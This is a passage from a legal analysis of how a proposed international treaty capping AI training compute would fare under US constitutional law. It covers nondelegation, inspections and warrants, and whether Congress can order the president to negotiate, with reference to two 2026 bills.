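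Randolph worried that if the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking to an international body or let other countries amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He read the statute to mean that Congress had done neither, which let him avoid deciding whether the Constitution forbids it. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think the limit bound American drivers.

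Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the ruling did not cover treaties in which the United States promises to obey an international tribunal. The ruling also did not cover what the protocol calls "adjustments", which change the phase-out schedule without a new ratification. Congress had included adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol, but for methyl bromide it tied the EPA to the schedule in effect on October 21, 1998.

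The decisions may still bind the United States under international law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006), a lawyer who had served on the American delegation recalled never hearing anyone suggest that the decisions had no legal force at all.

Changes to MIRI's thresholds would look more like adjustments, because the draft expressly lets the technical body modify the numbers. If Congress made it a crime to exceed "the limit set by the agreement, as amended from time to time", a court might have to answer the question that Randolph avoided. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its thresholds guesses and suggests that governments might settle such details separately, as they do for nuclear inspections. Leaving the numbers out of the treaty would not help, because senators would then be consenting to a cap without knowing its size.

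### Lawmaking by people Washington did not appoint

A developer challenging an adjustable cap would probably cite the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to make laws. Congress may let others fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle", and the Supreme Court has accepted very loose ones. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law letting the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, although people could go to prison for making them. By that standard, Congress could probably let an American official lower a training cap when better algorithms made smaller runs as dangerous as larger ones.

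The harder issue is who receives the power. The president can dismiss the attorney general, and Congress can call the attorney general to testify, but neither would have that authority over the director-general of an international body. In 1936 the Court refused to let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, and a challenger would argue that a foreign body is even less accountable to Americans. Defenders of the cap can reply that courts give Congress more room to delegate in foreign affairs, and that Congress could repeal the domestic ban at any time.

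The Appointments Clause raises a related problem. It requires the president to appoint officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the president alone, courts or department heads appoint junior ones. The Supreme Court applies it to people who hold a continuing office and exercise significant authority under American law. If the technical body's order to pause a run bound a Texas developer directly, the body's staff would seem to exercise such authority. The usual reply is that they hold an international office, not an American one.

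Courts have not settled that dispute. Under NAFTA, panels of trade experts could overrule American officials on certain import duties, and in 1997 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the panels without deciding whether they were constitutional. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the panels' binding power, the president could accept a panel's decision and order officials to follow it.

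### Putting an American decision in between

Other repairs work in much the same way, by making sure that someone in Washington agrees before a change binds a company.

Under MIRI's main draft, the United States could veto lasting changes to the limits. But the president's representative would cast the American vote, so the president and China could rewrite the cap together without Congress. The U.S. Senate (1997) faced this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It required the president to submit formal amendments as treaties, but for additions to the list of controlled chemicals it asked only for prompt notice, a report on the effects on industry and security, and consultation about whether to object.

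The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals changes by tacit acceptance. If the convention's executive council recommends a change and no country objects within 90 days, it takes effect. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, Congress could use those 90 days to press the president to object to a new training cap. The delay would be tolerable, since the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in 90 days at the rate of progress MIRI assumes. But silence would count as consent, so Congress could miss its chance if it wasn't paying attention.

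The safest fix is for an American agency to adopt each change as a domestic rule. Congress has used this approach for drugs since 1970. When certain treaties require the United States to control a drug, the attorney general issues an order placing it on a domestic schedule. Prosecutors then enforce American law made by an American official. For AI, Congress could give the job to the Commerce Department, but an ordinary rule takes far longer than the 30 days that an emergency change would last. The department would therefore need power to issue temporary orders, like the attorney general's power over new drugs. If it refused to adopt a required change, the United States would breach the agreement.

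Congress could also approve a cap that falls on a fixed schedule, so nobody would need to delegate the power to change it. Dividing the cap by three each year would lower it from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. But a fixed schedule cannot adjust to unexpected developments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

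### Warrants for chemical weapons inspectors

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm against its owner's wishes. They needed only an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime if the inspection follows a neutral plan.

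The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. Even there, the law has to limit inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would, according to Senate testimony published by the Cato Institute. AI developers probably do not qualify, since in 2015 the Court counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels.

A treaty cannot remove this protection, so the Senate had to address it before the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms won a compromise on warrants, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The compromise became the last of 28 conditions in the resolution of ratification, which passed 74 to 26. In a statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), President Clinton promised to carry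 out the conditions without giving up his constitutional powers.

Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1998. Under the section on *Warrants* in the U.S. Code, officials first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. What happens next depends on the type of inspection:

- For a routine inspection of a declared plant, officials seek an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if they show, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals and that the convention's procedures led to its selection. At most kinds of plant, officials can get a warrant for only one routine inspection a year.
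- A challenge inspection takes place when another country suspects cheating. Officials need a criminal warrant, with probable cause and a specific description of the place and the things to seize.

Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law. The convention allows for the warrant procedure, since its inspection rules let a country consider constitutional limits on searches when it grants access. But Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such general exception, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach.

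### The nuclear exclusion

The United States negotiated a broader right of refusal with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it does not have to accept the agency's inspections, but it has volunteered its civilian sites. In a 1998 agreement, the Additional Protocol, it gave inspectors wider access but kept a "national security exclusion". According to the Arms Control Association, the United States can deny access to activities of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides when. When it admits inspectors, it can restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets.

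At a hearing in January 2004, Mark Esper, a Pentagon official, told senators that the exclusion let the United States refuse access "anytime, anyplace". Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration had assured members that an inspection was very unlikely. The Senate consented to the protocol that March. Under rules Congress later enacted, found in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* chapter, inspectors cannot examine a company's pricing, patent or research data unless the protocol requires it.

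An exclusion this wide would ruin a training cap. Other countries could accept it in the nuclear agreement because nobody was relying on the inspectors to prove that the United States had no bombs. Under the cap, compliance by the United States and China would matter most. If the United States could close any site to inspectors without anyone else's agreement, China would demand the same right, and either country could conduct a prohibited run at a closed site.

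### Inside a data centre

Under MIRI's draft, if a Texas developer with a declared cluster wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, inspectors could read all the training code and data on site, with a log of what they opened. They could not remove data or storage devices, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version.

An administrative warrant would probably be enough for routine visits, such as checking chip serial numbers against the register. Congress might instead make consent to inspection a condition of permission to train, but courts sometimes reject conditions that force people to give up constitutional rights. Congress would also need to exempt Chinese inspectors from the export rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners.

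A suspected secret cluster would be much harder to inspect. If Congress copied the chemical weapons procedure, China would have to supply enough evidence for probable cause, and its best evidence might come from spies it did not want to expose. Satellite images of a warehouse giving off heat might not persuade a judge. The Senate may have demanded more in 1997 than the Fourth Amendment requires, so Congress could try a lower standard, but no court has approved one for this purpose. MIRI's main draft has the council approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. The 15-member council would need only a majority to approve one.

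Model weights need stronger protection than most trade secrets, because anyone who copies them has the model. The Senate's conditions on the chemical weapons treaty barred officials from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, and an AI agreement could similarly require inspectors to test models inside the data center. Another condition, a financial penalty for leaks, looks too weak for AI. The United States would withhold half its annual dues if an employee of the international organization leaked American business secrets and caused losses, and the organization neither waived that person's immunity nor satisfied the company. The Senate capped those dues at $25 million, so the penalty could not exceed about $12.5 million, far less than a leading model costs to develop.

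The company might also claim compensation from the American government. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if officials disclose them. In 2021 the Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, though it exempted ordinary safety inspections. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover inspectors who stayed in a data centre all year.

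Some of these problems would be smaller if Americans did the inspecting. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An American auditor could examine the weights and send other countries only the results. The network of safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues propose could work similarly if the American institute issued any order to pause a run in the United States. Developers would then deal with officials appointed under American law, but the United States and China would still have to trust each other's reports.

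## Can a statute order the president to seek an AI agreement?

Congress can declare by law that the United States wants an AI agreement, list what the agreement should contain and require officials to report on their progress. An order to open negotiations has a weaker legal basis. A federal appeals court refused to enforce one in 1993, and presidents of both parties have treated similar orders as advice.

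### Two bills from September 2026

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Most of the bill concerns conduct inside the United States. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, and make some violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

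The international part of the bill is short. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes it as "setting the international policy of the United States to pursue international agreements". The policy would also include working with allies and using measures such as export controls, so that nobody develops superintelligence anywhere.

Other descriptions make this part of the bill sound stronger. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said on September 3, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the bill would "direct the U.S. to pursue international agreements". Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that it would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue agreements banning superintelligent AI. The difference matters because a law that requires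 two departments to pursue agreements gives their officials a duty, which a law that only sets a policy may not do.

California Representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, announced a narrower bill on September 22 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would direct the State Department and other parts of the administration to negotiate safeguards with China, according to IANS. The safeguards would cover model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance. The two governments would also set up a hotline for urgent AI risks.

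The same bill would direct the Commerce Department to pursue protections against distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs and thereby copies some of the large model's abilities. It would remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts, and authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the talks every month. These provisions would cover most of what the hotline and testing agreements need, but they would not cover a cap on training.

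Neither bill has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills expire on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. President Trump could also veto them. In the week the sponsors presented the bills, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported.

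### From a request to a prohibition

Congress has used at least six kinds of clause to influence negotiations. The table ranks them by how much they demand of a president, starting with the least.

| Kind of clause | What Congress does | Enacted example |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress | Gives an opinion or makes a request | 1972 Jackson amendment, on equal missile limits |
| Statement of policy | Declares what US policy is or should be | Global Climate Protection Act of 1987 |
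| Negotiating objectives | Lists aims, usually in return for an easier vote later | 2015 trade act |
| Reporting duty | Requires officials to inform Congress | Yearly report on compliance with arms-control agreements |
| Order to negotiate | Requires officials to open talks | 1989 law on sea turtles |
| Ban on negotiating | Forbids officials to hold certain talks | 2011 Wolf Amendment, on China |

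The letter that 17 senators sent Trump in September ranks below all of these, because neither house voted on it.

A president can ignore a non-binding resolution from Congress, but it may be a sign of how a later vote will go. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate protocol that set binding limits for wealthy countries without new commitments from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, but never sent it to the Senate, where it would plainly have lost. Congress can also use non-binding recommendations to encourage an agreement, and the Congressional Research Service credits them with helping to bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the World Bank's founding articles.

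The Global Climate Protection Act is the nearest precedent for the Sanders-Casar clause. In it, Congress declared that United States policy "should seek to" achieve four goals, the last of which was to "work toward multilateral agreements". The act made the secretary of state responsible for coordinating the diplomacy and asked for a report within two years. President Reagan signed it in December 1987. In 1992 his successor signed the UN climate convention, and the Senate consented to it that October. It is hard to say how much the act contributed, because other governments were also pushing for an agreement and the scientific evidence was growing.

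Firmer wording does not necessarily produce more action. In the National Missile Defense Act of 1999, Congress declared it "the policy of the United States" to deploy a national missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible", and to seek further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. The Senate had passed its version 97 to 3. President Clinton signed the act, then announced in September 2000 that he would leave the deployment decision to the next president because he was not confident enough in the technology.

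Courts are also reluctant to find duties in general declarations. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a federal law's "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities expressed Congress's preference about their treatment but did not create rights that patients could enforce against a state.

Negotiating objectives differ from orders because Congress attaches a reward to them, such as the fast-track vote in the 2015 trade act. A president who preferred other aims could pursue them and give up the fast-track vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts this arrangement as long as the president is free to decline it.

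A statute that requires the president to report to Congress demands less than one that orders negotiations, but it is easier to defend in court. Congress needs information to write laws and approve budgets, so it has a strong claim to know what officials are doing. When Congress orders or forbids negotiations, however, it is exercising a power that presidents say belongs to them alone.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

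The Constitution gives neither Congress nor the president complete control of foreign policy. Under Article I, Congress regulates commerce with foreign nations, declares war, raises armies, punishes offences against international law and controls federal spending. Under Article II, the president appoints ambassadors and makes treaties, both with the Senate's consent, and receives foreign ambassadors. Neither article specifies who chooses the aims of a negotiation.

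Presidents' lawyers usually begin with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Two years earlier, Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban American arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. Prosecutors then charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given Roosevelt too much of its lawmaking power.

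The Supreme Court ruled against the company, and Justice George Sutherland used the occasion to describe the presidency in very broad terms. He called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He wrote that the Senate cannot intrude on negotiation and that "Congress itself is powerless to invade it".

Those words were not necessary to decide the case, because Roosevelt had done what Congress allowed, as Justice Jackson pointed out in his 1952 Youngstown opinion. Jackson read Sutherland as suggesting that a president might act abroad without Congress's authority, but not that a president might act against a statute.

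The Supreme Court first sided with a president in such a conflict in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). In 2002 Congress had passed a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed on their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there that year, sued on his behalf. Six justices held that the passport rule was unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that only the president can recognise foreign states and their territory, so Congress could not make the president contradict that position in an official document. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

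Government lawyers, citing *Curtiss-Wright*, had asked the Court for a much broader holding that the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations in general. Justice Anthony Kennedy declined in his majority opinion. He wrote that a president does not alone determine "the whole content of the Nation's foreign policy", and that Congress keeps its ordinary checks on the executive in foreign affairs.

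Kennedy also wrote that the president has "the sole power to negotiate treaties", so lawyers on both sides of a dispute over an AI bill could quote him. Congress's lawyers would say that deciding to seek limits on AI is part of the content of foreign policy, which the two branches share, while the president's lawyers would say that an order to open talks interferes with negotiation. Kennedy's remark about negotiation was not needed to decide a case about passports, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on an order to negotiate.

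The Supreme Court has treated an instruction from Congress to work with other countries as a source of presidential power. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and instructed the president to work with other countries on a strategy for bringing democracy there. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law, partly because it weakened the president's position in those efforts. The justices reasoned that Congress's instruction gave the president the full authority of the national government, which corresponds to the strongest of the Youngstown categories. They were not asked whether the president could have refused the instruction.

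If Congress ordered a president to negotiate common AI testing rules with China, a developer might cite that ruling to argue that a stricter state testing law undercut the talks. The sponsors may not want this, and Congress could prevent it by stating in the bill that state laws remain in force.

### The order to negotiate about sea turtles

In 1989 Congress required the secretary of state to "initiate negotiations as soon as possible" for agreements to protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. The negotiations were to include countries whose fishing boats harmed the turtles. By the late 1980s American fishing boats had to use nets that let turtles escape, and Congress was trying to extend that protection abroad. The same law restricted shrimp imports from countries whose boats harmed the turtles.

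Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued to make the government carry out the law. In *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the order to negotiate. Citing the president's authority over foreign relations, the court held that Congress had violated the separation of powers by requiring the executive to start discussions with foreign nations.

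The Liccardo-Kiley bill's main clause is very similar, since it would direct the State Department to negotiate with a named country. *Earth Island* binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where several leading AI developers are based. A court elsewhere could decide differently. If it took *Zivotofsky* seriously, though, it might at least have to explain why foreign commerce, which Congress regulates, should be treated like recognition, a power that belongs only to the president. But a group suing over an AI bill would probably also struggle to show that the lack of negotiations had injured it.

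Winning in court might not achieve much either. A judge could order officials to request a meeting with their Chinese counterparts, but could hardly decide whether the Americans had offered enough or given up too early, so a president who opposed limits on AI could satisfy the order with one unproductive meeting.

The United States did help negotiate a regional convention on protecting sea turtles. It was finished in 1996, and the Senate consented to it in 2000. By then other governments had a reason to cooperate, because they wanted to keep selling shrimp to Americans.

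Congress has sometimes made an order easier for presidents to accept by letting officials decide when it applies. Since 1988 the law has required the Treasury secretary to open negotiations with certain countries that manipulate their currencies for a trade advantage. The secretary decides whether a country is manipulating its currency this way, and can skip the talks if they would seriously harm vital economic or security interests. An AI bill could likewise require talks only after officials found that another country was close to a dangerous capability, and let the president postpone them for a stated reason.

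### The ban on dealing with China

Congress has also tried to stop negotiations. An unrepealed 1913 law bars the executive from accepting an invitation to an international conference without specific authority from Congress. Presidents have largely disregarded it. A newer ban, named after Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia, led to an open dispute.

Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that writes the budgets for NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April 2011 Congress barred both from using their funds to cooperate or coordinate "bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law specifically allowed it. Despite the ban, the science office took part in two meetings with Chinese officials in Washington the next month.

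The Office of Legal Counsel defended the science office in September 2011. It reasoned that the president chooses which officials conduct diplomacy, and that Congress cannot use its control of spending to take that choice away. It concluded that the ban was invalid only when applied to diplomacy the science office conducted for the president, so Congress could still restrict other projects with China.

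The Government Accountability Office disagreed the following month. It found that the science office had spent about $3,500 on the meetings in violation of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not made available. The auditors said it was not their job to judge whether an enacted law was constitutional, so they had to presume that it was. Nobody took the dispute to court. Congress cut the science office's budget by about a third for the next year.

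Without going to court, the president's officials were able to hold the meetings, and Congress was able to penalize them for it. Congress has kept renewing the ban, but later versions let the office go ahead if it first certifies to the spending committees that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology to China and involves no officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses.

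The Wolf Amendment still affects AI diplomacy. If Michael Kratsios's science office joined the dialogue with China, it would have to give the committees that certification or rely on the 2011 opinion. The ban does not cover the Treasury, which led the first round. The Liccardo-Kiley bill would lift some barriers to technical discussions, and its drafters would have to decide whether to lift the ban too.

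### When presidents sign but object

Presidents rarely veto a large bill because they dislike one clause. Instead, they often sign it and issue a signing statement, which explains how the administration will interpret the new law.

The International Religious Freedom Act of 1998 directed President Clinton to negotiate with certain foreign governments and to keep Congress informed about the negotiations. Clinton supported most of the act, but he wrote that he would treat this provision as "precatory", meaning as a request. President Biden did something similar in August 2023, when he signed a law approving a trade agreement with Taiwan. The law required trade officials to let congressional committees review drafts of any further agreement before sharing them with Taiwan. Biden wrote that his administration would treat such requirements as non-binding where they interfered with his power to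 negotiate.

Presidents have not been consistent about this. The Congressional Research Service points out that they have raised no objection when signing other laws that order them to pursue agreements. A signing statement also cannot change a statute, and the next president can disregard the statement. In 2006 the American Bar Association opposed using signing statements to claim a right to ignore parts of a law. It argued that a president who thinks a bill is unconstitutional should veto it.

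If Congress attached the Liccardo-Kiley bill to an annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, Trump could sign it and add a one-sentence signing statement calling the order to negotiate advisory. A president who wanted an AI agreement would have no reason to object. After *Crosby*, that president's lawyers might even welcome the order, because it would strengthen the legal authority for the talks.

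### The case for Congress

Many scholars think executive branch lawyers have turned the president's limited power over diplomacy into an enormous one. In *The Runaway Presidential Power over Diplomacy*, Jean Galbraith (2022) argued that the executive branch has overstated the president's exclusive control. Galbraith collected examples of its lawyers' claims, including that Congress cannot declare American policy on foreign corruption or instruct officials how to vote at the World Bank. The power to speak for the country does not automatically include the power to decide what the country wants.

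The history of the "sole organ" phrase supports this view. Sutherland took it from John Marshall's 1800 speech in the House, made before Marshall became chief justice. As Louis Fisher (2006) explained in *The "Sole Organ" Doctrine*, Marshall was defending President John Adams for handing over a man whom Britain wanted for murder, as a treaty required. Marshall argued that Adams was the right official to carry out a policy the country had already adopted by treaty, so the speech is weak evidence about who may set a new one.

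In practice, Congress also has more influence than the executive's legal opinions suggest. It has passed many laws that tell American representatives how to use the country's "voice and vote" in international organisations. In 1989, for example, it told the American representative at the World Bank not to support projects with serious environmental effects unless the bank had assessed those effects beforehand. Kristina Daugirdas's *Congress Underestimated* (2013) found that such laws had shaped both American policy at the bank and the bank itself, even though presidents had constitutional objections to some of the instructions. This influence did not come from the instructions alone, because Congress also controlled money the bank wanted.

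The president's side replies, partly on practical grounds, that negotiators need to choose when to talk, what to offer first and when to walk away. If a statute ordered the United States to reach an AI agreement by June, Chinese negotiators could wait until May and ask for more. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel contends that Congress may not dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of international negotiations.

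That formula is stronger when applied to timing than to objectives. A deadline or an order to meet on a certain day interferes directly with negotiation, whereas Congress has openly listed trade objectives for decades, and *Zivotofsky* supports its claim to help set the country's goals. Under current case law, a statement of policy on AI is very likely valid, but an order to negotiate is probably unenforceable. Congress's safest method is to offer something a president needs, such as money or a quick vote on the resulting agreement.

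### Would such a law bypass the Senate?

Some people object on more basic grounds to a bill that makes an AI treaty a national goal. They argue that if Congress can decide by statute that the country will seek a treaty, the House gets a say that the founders refused it, and senators in the minority lose influence over a decision that the two-thirds rule was meant to protect.

The objection gets stronger if the same bill changes domestic law. Suppose Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill and a treaty with the same ban reached the Senate three years later. The ban would already apply to American companies. A senator who disliked it could vote against the treaty, but defeating it would leave Americans bound and other countries free. Thirty-four senators could still block the treaty, but not the domestic ban, which would matter most to their constituents.

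Supporters of such a law can answer that it makes no international commitment. If the Sanders-Casar bill passed, neither the United States nor China would have any obligation to the other under it, and Congress could later repeal it without breaking a promise. The two-thirds rule protects the minority against commitments to other countries, and it was never meant to stop a majority from regulating American companies.

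The Senate would also vote on the bill, and 41 senators could normally block it. If the bill passed, a president who wanted a treaty would still have to negotiate one, submit it to the Senate and win the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Congress named multilateral climate agreements as a goal in 1987, but the Senate still approved the 1992 climate convention as a treaty. The Senate has also started the process itself. In 1948 it adopted the Vandenberg Resolution, which encouraged President Truman to pursue defence arrangements with other countries, and in 1949 it consented to the North Atlantic Treaty.

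The House took a similar view of its own role in 1796. Many members opposed the Jay Treaty with Britain, which the Senate had already approved, and the House asked President Washington for the negotiators' papers. He refused, arguing in part that the House had no share in making treaties. The House then resolved that it claimed no such share, but that it could decide freely whether to pass any laws a treaty needed. A training cap would need such laws, so letting the House help set the goal would at least show early on whether it was likely to pass them.

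These answers deal with most of the objection, but only if the resulting agreement is a treaty in the American sense. The Sanders-Casar summary refers to "international agreements", which could take any of the binding forms. A president might sign an agreement with China and tell the Senate that Congress had already approved it by making such agreements national policy. The Obama administration made a comparable argument about the anti-counterfeiting agreement, and *Dames & Moore* gives such arguments some support. If the argument succeeded, the Senate would not vote on the agreement as a treaty, and 34 senators would lose the chance to defeat it.

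A domestic ban would also let the president argue, as the United States did for the mercury convention, that existing American law already satisfied the agreement. Senators who voted for the ban expecting to be able to repeal it could then fairly complain.

Congress can remove most of this risk by stating that the act authorises no binding agreement, and by barring the president from concluding one without either Senate consent to a treaty or a further law. Sponsors who want to reassure the Senate's minority completely could allow only the treaty route, but any binding agreement would then need 67 votes.

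That leaves political pressure. Once Congress has announced that the country wants a treaty, a senator who votes against it has to explain why, and foreign governments may blame the Senate if the treaty fails. The Constitution does not protect senators from this pressure, which they also face whenever a president signs a popular agreement and asks for their consent.

### The two bills, clause by clause

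The table classifies the parts of each bill that concern diplomacy. These classifications could change if the final wording differs from the sponsors' summary and the press accounts. For example, changing "shall" to "should" could move a clause from one kind to another.

| Bill | Clause | Kind | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar | National policy of pursuing agreements and working with allies | Statement of policy | Valid, but a court would not enforce it |
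| Sanders-Casar | New AI department must work with the State Department to pursue agreements | Order to negotiate | The departments can be told to cooperate; a president could treat the rest as advice |
| Sanders-Casar | Export controls as part of that policy | Statement of policy | Valid; Congress could also order the controls directly |
| Liccardo-Kiley | State Department and others must negotiate with China | Order to negotiate | Probably unenforceable |
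| Liccardo-Kiley | Talks to cover testing, audits, transparency, incidents and verification | Negotiating objectives | Valid as guidance; stronger with a fast vote attached |
| Liccardo-Kiley | Hotline with China | Order to negotiate | Depends on China's agreement |
| Liccardo-Kiley | Commerce Department must pursue protections against distillation | Order to negotiate, if it means talks with China | Valid for action at home; probably unenforceable for talks |
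| Liccardo-Kiley | Monthly updates to Congress | Reporting duty | Mostly valid; a president may withhold negotiating positions |
| Liccardo-Kiley | Participants may not share trade secrets or sensitive security information | Partial ban on what they may discuss | Valid for private experts; open to challenge for the president's negotiators |
| Liccardo-Kiley | Lifting legal barriers and authorising $100 million | Ordinary legislation | Valid, but Congress must provide the money in a separate law |

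The technical clauses may achieve more than the diplomatic ones. Liccardo argued that much technical work must be done before political leaders can usefully negotiate, according to IANS. Congress can pay for that work, and let private experts discuss testing methods with Chinese counterparts, without ordering the president to do anything. If a later president decided to negotiate, American officials would already have tests to propose.

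The sponsors could also strengthen the order to negotiate by adding an incentive. Congress might promise a vote within 90 days, without amendments, on any agreement with China that met the bill's objectives on testing, audits and verification. A president could still refuse to negotiate, or pursue a different agreement, but would then lose the fast vote.

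## Can a domestic AI law steer other countries without ordering negotiations?

Congress can put pressure on other governments without ordering the president to negotiate with them. It can pass a rule clearly within its power, such as a limit on imports, and make the rule depend on what other countries do. Those countries then have a reason to change their own laws, even without talks.

The 1989 sea-turtle law worked this way. A court refused to enforce its order to negotiate, but the same law also restricted shrimp imports, using the four parts that such laws usually have:

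- **A rule.** From May 1991, importers could not bring in shrimp caught in ways that might harm sea turtles.
- **A condition about foreign conduct.** The ban did not apply to a country that protected turtles with a programme comparable to the American one and whose boats caught turtles at a comparable rate. It also spared countries whose fishing posed no threat to turtles.
- **An official who certifies the condition.** Each year the president, who passed the job to the State Department, had to certify to Congress which countries qualified.
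- **A consequence.** A certified country could sell its shrimp in the United States, and other countries could not.

### Why courts accept these laws

Companies hurt by such laws have argued that Congress was handing its lawmaking power to the president. The Supreme Court first rejected that argument in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American ships. In 1810 Congress offered both countries the same terms. If one stopped violating neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, trade restrictions would return only against the country that had not stopped. That November, President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped. The Court held that Congress could make the return of restrictions depend on such an event.

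Madison was wrong about France, which kept seizing American ships. The restrictions still took effect against Britain and added to the tension that led to war in 1812. A certification can have full legal effect even when it is mistaken, which is a serious weakness if the certification concerns secret AI training.

The leading case is *Field v. Clark* (1892). In the Tariff Act of 1890, Congress let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. But the president had to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and rates Congress had already set would then apply. Marshall Field and other importers argued that this gave the president lawmaking and treaty-making power. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, calling him "the mere agent of the lawmaking department" because he only had to determine whether the event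 Congress had specified had occurred.

The justices relied heavily on past practice. In 1817, for example, Congress barred foreign ships from bringing in plaster of Paris from places where American ships could not load it. President Monroe later issued proclamations under that law on trade with Nova Scotia and New Brunswick. Justice Lucius Lamar and Chief Justice Melville Fuller objected that the 1890 act went further, because "unreasonable" is a policy judgment, not a fact. Two weeks after the decision, President Harrison restored duties on goods from Colombia, Haiti and Venezuela. Brazil and Spain had already made deals that kept their goods duty-free.

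In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge had used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical that Germany made more cheaply, from four cents a pound to six. The Court announced the "intelligible principle" test and added that Congress can let an official decide when a law takes effect if the right time depends on future conditions.

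### What the recent rulings change

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) kept the *Hampton* test and upheld the system by which phone companies pay to subsidise service in poor and rural areas. Under that test, Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of an official's power. It must also give more guidance when the official's decision will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical point. A cap on AI training could have large economic effects, so its sponsors would be wise to write the numerical limit into the statute.

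The challenger's odds would still be poor. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935. (It evidently counts the 1936 coal case, about power given to private companies, separately.)

Some justices want a stricter test, but a well-drafted conditional law would probably pass that too. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch would have struck down a law that let the attorney general decide how to register people convicted of sex offences before the law passed. According to Just Security's *The National Security Delegation*, he and the two justices who joined him would still let Congress make a law depend on an official's finding of fact, and would allow more discretion in foreign affairs. SCOTUSblog adds that Gorsuch did not disapprove of *Hampton*.

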